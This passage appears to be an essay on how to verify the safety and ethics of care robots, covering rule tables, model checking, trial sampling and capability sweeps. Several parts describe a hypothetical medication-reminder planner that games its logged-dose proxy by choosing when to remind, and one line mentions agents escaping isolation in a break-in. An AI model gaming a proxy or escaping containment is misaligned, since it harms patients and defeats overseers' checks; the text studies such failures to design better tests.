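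The firmest limit on a robot is an ability it lacks. ElliQ cannot access or manage the user's financial data, even if the user asks, and no clever wording can change this if the software really has no access. But the boundaries that designers declare are not always real. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got past their supposed isolation. A robot that lacks an ability may also persuade someone else to act for it. The user can still access the money, so the company's separate promise not to use the relationship for selling matters.

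A stricter design would use the language model only to interpret speech. Qiu and colleagues describe a few robots in which the model maps a spoken command to one of a limited set of functions. In a reminder robot, the model could translate "not now, I'm on the phone" into the perception "refused medication". The robot would then apply the Andersons' principle to choose one of the six actions, and speak a fixed sentence. An inspector could still read the whole table. The model might misclassify a complaint about dizziness as a plain refusal, but it could not make up a frightening story.

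### Keeping the limits on purpose

Machine ethicists can reply that designers need not give a pill reminder unscripted speech. Misselhorn accepts that a general moral problem solver may be impossible to build, but thinks moral reasoning for a single domain may be feasible. Developers still choose narrow designs, such as the HomeCare System and Robbie. Hello Robot's founders present simplicity as an advantage, and Brian Marquis says the prompts help him remember to wash.

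Such limits are hard to maintain partly because people do not keep to scripted phrases. When a user told an older voice assistant that it was their 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas, it replied that it didn't know how to help with that. Qiu and colleagues describe a robot in a geriatric day-care unit that misunderstood people less often after its developers refined it and added a language model. Its usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100. A designer who refuses this upgrade to keep the action set small has to accept more misunderstandings, which can be dangerous when the subject is medicine.

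Buyers also want one machine to do many jobs. Misselhorn lists medicines, meals, help with getting out of bed, responses to falls, therapy and entertainment. She also thinks care robots should understand natural language because many users have few technical skills. She concludes that care robots must be either extremely specialized or highly complex. Few families could afford a separate $30,000 robot for each task. Intuition Robotics plans to increase ElliQ's autonomy over time.

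Supervision is the hardest limit to keep. Misselhorn notes that the argument that care robots help people stay at home assumes that nobody has to watch the robots permanently. For now, relatives often do part of the work. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) gave nine people with dementia a therapy robot for a week. Participants completed nearly half of the scheduled sessions, a higher rate than is typical when caregivers lead the therapy, but family members often helped to start them.

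Brenda Marquis can now leave Brian with Robbie while she buys groceries or plays mahjong. The robot's protocol is on their wall, so before she goes she can check what it will prompt him to do. A relative who leaves someone with a conversational robot has no such list of prompts to check.

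## How to tell when a rule set is no longer adequate

Brenda Marquis can check Robbie's rules by reading the protocol on her wall, and an inspector could check the Andersons' 2017 robot by reading through its 1,024 situations. Nobody has a capability scale for care robots on which to mark the level where such checking becomes impossible and explicit rules stop being adequate. Engineers can instead test a particular robot by reading through every case, proving statements about its software, sampling its behaviour, or strengthening its optimizer and measuring the results. These tests establish different things and stop working at different points.

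### Reading every case

Each additional yes/no perception doubles the number of situations. Twenty perceptions give about a million situations, and thirty give about a billion. At thirty seconds each, a billion situations would take about a thousand years to read without a break. One person working full time could read about 240,000 in a year, so reading by hand becomes impractical at around 18 perceptions. Every system that Feng and colleagues studied tracked at least 20 conditions, so some robots are already past that point.

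Giving the 2017 robot a planner or a fuller memory would add far more to the inspector's work than giving it another sensor. A robot that chooses one of six actions at each of ten steps has 6¹⁰ possible action sequences, or about 60 million. If its choices also depend on everything it has perceived so far, ten yes/no perceptions over ten steps give 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, a number with 31 digits. The 2017 robot avoids this because it does not plan, and it remembers earlier situations only through perceptions such as "reminded".

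Computers can search state spaces far too large for people to read. *PROSKILL* (2024) reports on a robot program with about 1.5 billion state classes, which are groups of equivalent states. Building the full set took one processor 112 hours. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, mentions a model of a domestic assistant robot that needed about ten gigabytes of memory for each safety property. Many laptops now have that much memory.

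A computer can check a billion situations, but it checks only what someone has asked it to check. A result can also be true for an uninteresting reason. In the *PROSKILL* program, one condition on landing held only because nothing in that setup could make it false. Similarly, a check might show that a reminder robot never records a reminder during a phone call, simply because the robot cannot detect phone calls.

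### Proving statements about the software

The usual method of proof is *model checking*, in which a program works through every state the software can reach and tests whether a logical statement holds in all of them. If the statement fails, the program lists the steps that lead to the failure.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied this to Winfield's robot, which was built to keep stand-ins for humans out of a hole, in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. They rewrote the part that chooses actions so that the checker could handle it, and gave it four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: a human falls in the hole, the robot falls in, a human collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four, and the checker explored them all. The program never chose an action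 predicted to put a human in the hole unless every other action was predicted to do so too.

The proof is stronger evidence than any number of successful trials because it covers every combination. But it assumes the robot's predictions are correct. If the robot wrongly predicts that a human will stop before the hole, it can make the choice that the proof guarantees and still let the human fall.

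A proof about the robot's surroundings also depends on how well the model represents them. Dennis and colleagues put the same program in a simulated five-by-five grid with two humans. The simulated robot always saved one human, and the other had about a 72% chance of falling in. In Winfield's real arena, the robot often saved neither stand-in, because it kept turning back. It could not abandon a rescue halfway in the simulation, because it could reach any square in a single move.

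Engineers can close part of this gap. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a checker that examines the robot's actual program before anyone switches the robot on, but its proof doesn't cover the sensors or the home.

The number of options can also make a proof impractical. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a robot that ranks possible tasks by Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics. Under each law, either of two tasks can be better or they can tie, so the three laws give 3³, or 27, combinations of results. Three tasks make three pairs to compare, which gives 3⁹, or 19,683. The check took under a minute with two tasks and about three days with three, even after the researchers excluded inconsistent comparisons.

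#### The house that would not evacuate

A program can also follow its rules perfectly when the rules are wrong. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes earlier proofs as showing that an agent selects the most ethical plan "according to a specified policy". Researchers can check the policy itself by writing down what should happen in a particular scenario and testing for that.

In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues studied a smart home that could turn on the lights, start a games console or evacuate the residents. They proved that whenever the system registered a fire, it would eventually try to evacuate the residents, no matter what else happened or in what order, such as night falling or a parent wrapping presents. The result held for a version that added up the value of outcomes and for one based on Kant's principle against using people merely as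 means.

Dennis and Fisher explain that a third version failed because it followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The programmers had given "lights on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10. People could not leave in the dark, so turning on the lights was a slightly bad means to their safety, and the system ruled out the evacuation.

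Even the programmers, who were specialists, had not foreseen this. Dennis and Fisher conclude that having the people affected read and approve a set of values is not enough, since many of them would have missed the problem too. The same applies to Misselhorn's proposal that care robots should learn how each user ranks their values. A user could approve every answer and still get a robot that does something they would never want. Rerunning the scenario checks after each change could catch this, but only in scenarios somebody had written down.

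Engineers have to look for missing rules by asking people. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports interviews in which academic experts reviewed an assistive care robot's rules one at a time and then said whether any were missing.

Proofs about individual devices may not hold when the devices are used together. Rossi and Mattei (2018) warn in *Building Ethically Bounded AI* that combining AI systems is risky even if each one stays within its ethical limits. If a robot and a phone app each obey a limit of six reminders a day, the patient may get twelve a day.

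### Sampling behaviour

Trials in real homes can reveal problems that a proof leaves out, such as a patient who cannot hear the robot. If a robot fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. After 3,000 trials with no failures, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

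A failure rate of 0.1% may not be low enough. In 10,000 homes with four reminders a day, it would mean 40 failures daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

The trials must also be independent and resemble normal use. A robot that reminds one patient four times a day will complete 3,000 reminders in about two years, but they all involve the same person and rooms, and perhaps the same hearing aid, so they provide little evidence about other patients.

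An agent that searches causes a more serious problem. Suppose a loophole works only while the patient is on the phone to his daughter, and one randomly timed reminder in 10,000 coincides with a call. A test of 3,000 such reminders has about a 74% chance of including no calls. This hardly matters for a scripted robot, which will still meet the situation only once in 10,000 reminders. But a planner that controls the timing can wait for the call. If the daughter calls every day and the planner saves one of its four daily reminders for the call, the situation occurs in a quarter of all reminders, 2,500 times as often as with random timing.

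The calculation was correct for situations that arose by chance, but the planner chooses its situations. Testers can avoid this mistake by running the complete planner for whole days and counting each day as one trial. If 3,000 suitably varied days produce no failures, the bound applies to that planner with that amount of search. It stops applying if the planner learns from its logs or if a faster processor lets it compare more plans.

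### Strengthening the optimizer

A *capability sweep* tests what such an upgrade would do. The tester keeps the rule and the proxy fixed, makes the optimizer stronger in steps, and measures the proxy and the true outcome separately at each step. Pan and colleagues used this method and varied the agents' size, training, actions and observations. A sweep that changes only one of these could miss a problem caused by another.

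The tester could let the hypothetical reminder planner compare 3 plans a day, then 30, 300 and 3,000, and at each step record the number of doses in the log and the number of pills the patient swallowed. If both numbers rise together, logged doses are a working proxy over that range. If logged doses rise while the pill count falls, the planner has probably found a loophole. The pill count has to come from a source the planner cannot influence, such as a nurse. Otherwise, the tester may be measuring the proxy twice.

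The result may not hold at the next step. In the earlier example, logged doses and swallowed pills rose together over the first three plans. A straight line through those results predicts about 3.5 pills a day for the television plan, but the patient swallowed only 1.5. There was no sign of this drop in the first three results.

After finding several such drops, Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from visible trends would not catch every case of reward hacking. A sweep is therefore good evidence only up to the strongest optimizer it includes. If a robot will compare 300 plans when sold, its engineer should also test it comparing far more, so that a modest upgrade stays within the tested range, although a drop could still occur just beyond that range.

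A tester also cannot responsibly let increasingly strong planners experiment on patients who need their medicine. Most of a sweep would have to be run in simulation, where the planner may exploit errors in the simulated patient and miss loopholes that exist with real patients. A short supervised trial with harmless vitamin tablets could check some of the simulated results.

### Local behaviour and distant consequences

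All four tests examine what a system does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that examining behaviour works for machines built for one domain but will fail for general ones. The engineers of a nuclear reactor can anticipate specific faults, such as a failed valve, and make each one harmless. This approach is *local* because it checks the machine's response to particular events. A general AI would act in thousands of situations that nobody had anticipated, and there may be no simple way to describe good behaviour in all of them.

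The system's designers would instead have to specify its distant consequences, for example that its actions do not harm people. This can guide the system's choices only if the system predicts consequences. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the designers to an engineer who has no idea how an aeroplane will fly but promises that it is very safe. They conclude that designers would have to verify what the system is trying to do.

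The argument is convincing for systems that search, but the line between narrow and general machines is in the wrong place for care robots. Deep Blue was narrow and still unpredictable, but its programmers could trust it because the rules of chess define a win exactly. A planner for medication reminders may be just as narrow and unpredictable, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a good day for the patient.

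#### Breadth against depth

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe a more gradual change. In their framework, an agent with limited computing power has to divide it between two things. *Moral breadth*, *b*, is the number of people or other entities that the agent represents separately, plus the number of connections between them. *Moral depth*, *H*, is the number of steps ahead that it predicts. Their simplified cost model is

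α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ ≤ *B*

where *B* is the computing budget, α and β are positive constants, and *p* is at least 1. If the budget is large compared with α*b*, the greatest possible depth is roughly proportional to *b*^(−1/*p*).

Suppose a robot represents a patient, a nurse and the connection between them, so that *b* = 3. Adding the patient's daughter and her connections to the other two makes *b* = 6. If *p* = 1, a robot that could predict eight hours ahead can now predict only about four.

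Looking further ahead can change which decision is best. In one example, a moderator can sanction two extremists in an online network, or also sanction the person who connects them to everyone else. Sanctioning all three is better when judged two steps ahead but worse when judged ten steps ahead, because by then the connector's resentment has had time to spread through the network.

Greater depth helps in this example because Kanwal and colleagues assume that the agent's measure of welfare is correct. The loophole critique concerns agents whose measure is wrong, and for them greater depth can make things worse. An upgrade can have both effects at once. A reminder planner that looks further ahead may predict that nagging in the morning will make the patient refuse his evening pill, and may also find the television trick.

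The framework suggests another way rules can become inadequate. Kanwal and colleagues treat rules as a way to save effort, since an agent need not evaluate options that a rule forbids. But as an agent takes account of more people and longer periods, more rules apply to each plan and fewer plans satisfy them all, and eventually there may be none. For example, a robot that must give a reminder for every dose, but no more than six reminders a day, can follow both rules if the patient takes four doses at different times, but not if he takes seven.

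This change has no obvious threshold, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky see a difference in kind between narrow and general systems. However, *Bounded Morality* is a theoretical framework, and nobody has measured α, β or *p* for a care robot. It explains why rules might suit some tasks better than others, but it doesn't give engineers a number to use.

### One threshold or several?

Buyers and regulators could apply a single threshold without understanding each design, and manufacturers would know in advance when they needed a new safety case. A single threshold can also be accurate for one product with one adjustable setting. For example, if a sweep of that setting shows that a planner works well with up to 3,000 plans a day, the manufacturer can set a limit of 300.

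A general threshold would have to combine abilities that cause different problems. More perceptions make a rule table too long to read, while control over timing undermines a sampling bound even if the table is short. In Pan and colleagues' traffic task, finer control did harm that even a limit on the proxy score would have missed. With language models, changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model.

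Manufacturers would do better to state which test supports their safety claim and which changes would invalidate it. They would then repeat the relevant tests whenever a robot got a new sensor, a longer planning horizon, a new target or a new language model, or began learning during use. This is more work than comparing a score with a threshold, but it focuses testing on what has changed.

| Test | Scripted reminder | Planner | Conversational agent |
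|---|---|---|---|
| Read every case | Possible up to about 18 perceptions | Possible only for a short list of approved plans | Possible only for fixed parts around the language model |
| Prove statements | Can cover every choice of action | Can cover the choice among plans, but not the predictions about them | Can cover fixed limits, but not what the model chooses to say |
| Sample behaviour | Measures errors from sensors and the home | Valid for whole days with an unchanged planner | Valid only for the model, prompt, target and kinds of patient in the test |
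| Sweep capability | Has no optimizer to strengthen | The most informative test | Must vary prompts and targets as well as the model |

For the scripted reminder, an inspector can determine whether the rules contain a loophole, then run trials to measure how often the robot misreads a situation.

The planner is harder to check. A computer could list all 60 million ten-step sequences of six possible actions and remove those that break a stated rule, but it would still need to predict how the patient would react to the rest. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes ETHAN, a system in which a planner proposes plans and labels each with the ethical principles it affects. Researchers proved that ETHAN would choose a plan that violated a principle only if all the other plans were worse. The proof did not cover the planner, because planning and learning are inherently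 difficult to verify. If the planner labeled the plan to ask for four button presses at breakfast as violating nothing, a system like ETHAN could choose it without contradicting the proof. A sweep with an independent pill count has a better chance of finding such a plan.

The available tests cannot rule out loopholes in what a conversational agent says. Dennis and Fisher write that formally verifying systems that learn their ethics purely from data may be beyond current methods, although informal testing is still possible. An engineer could prove that the robot never approaches the patient more than six times a day, and could run 3,000 varied conversations to look for threats or lies. If someone then gave the robot a target of four logged doses a day, the proof would still hold, but the conversations would have tested the robot before the target gave it a new reason to speak.
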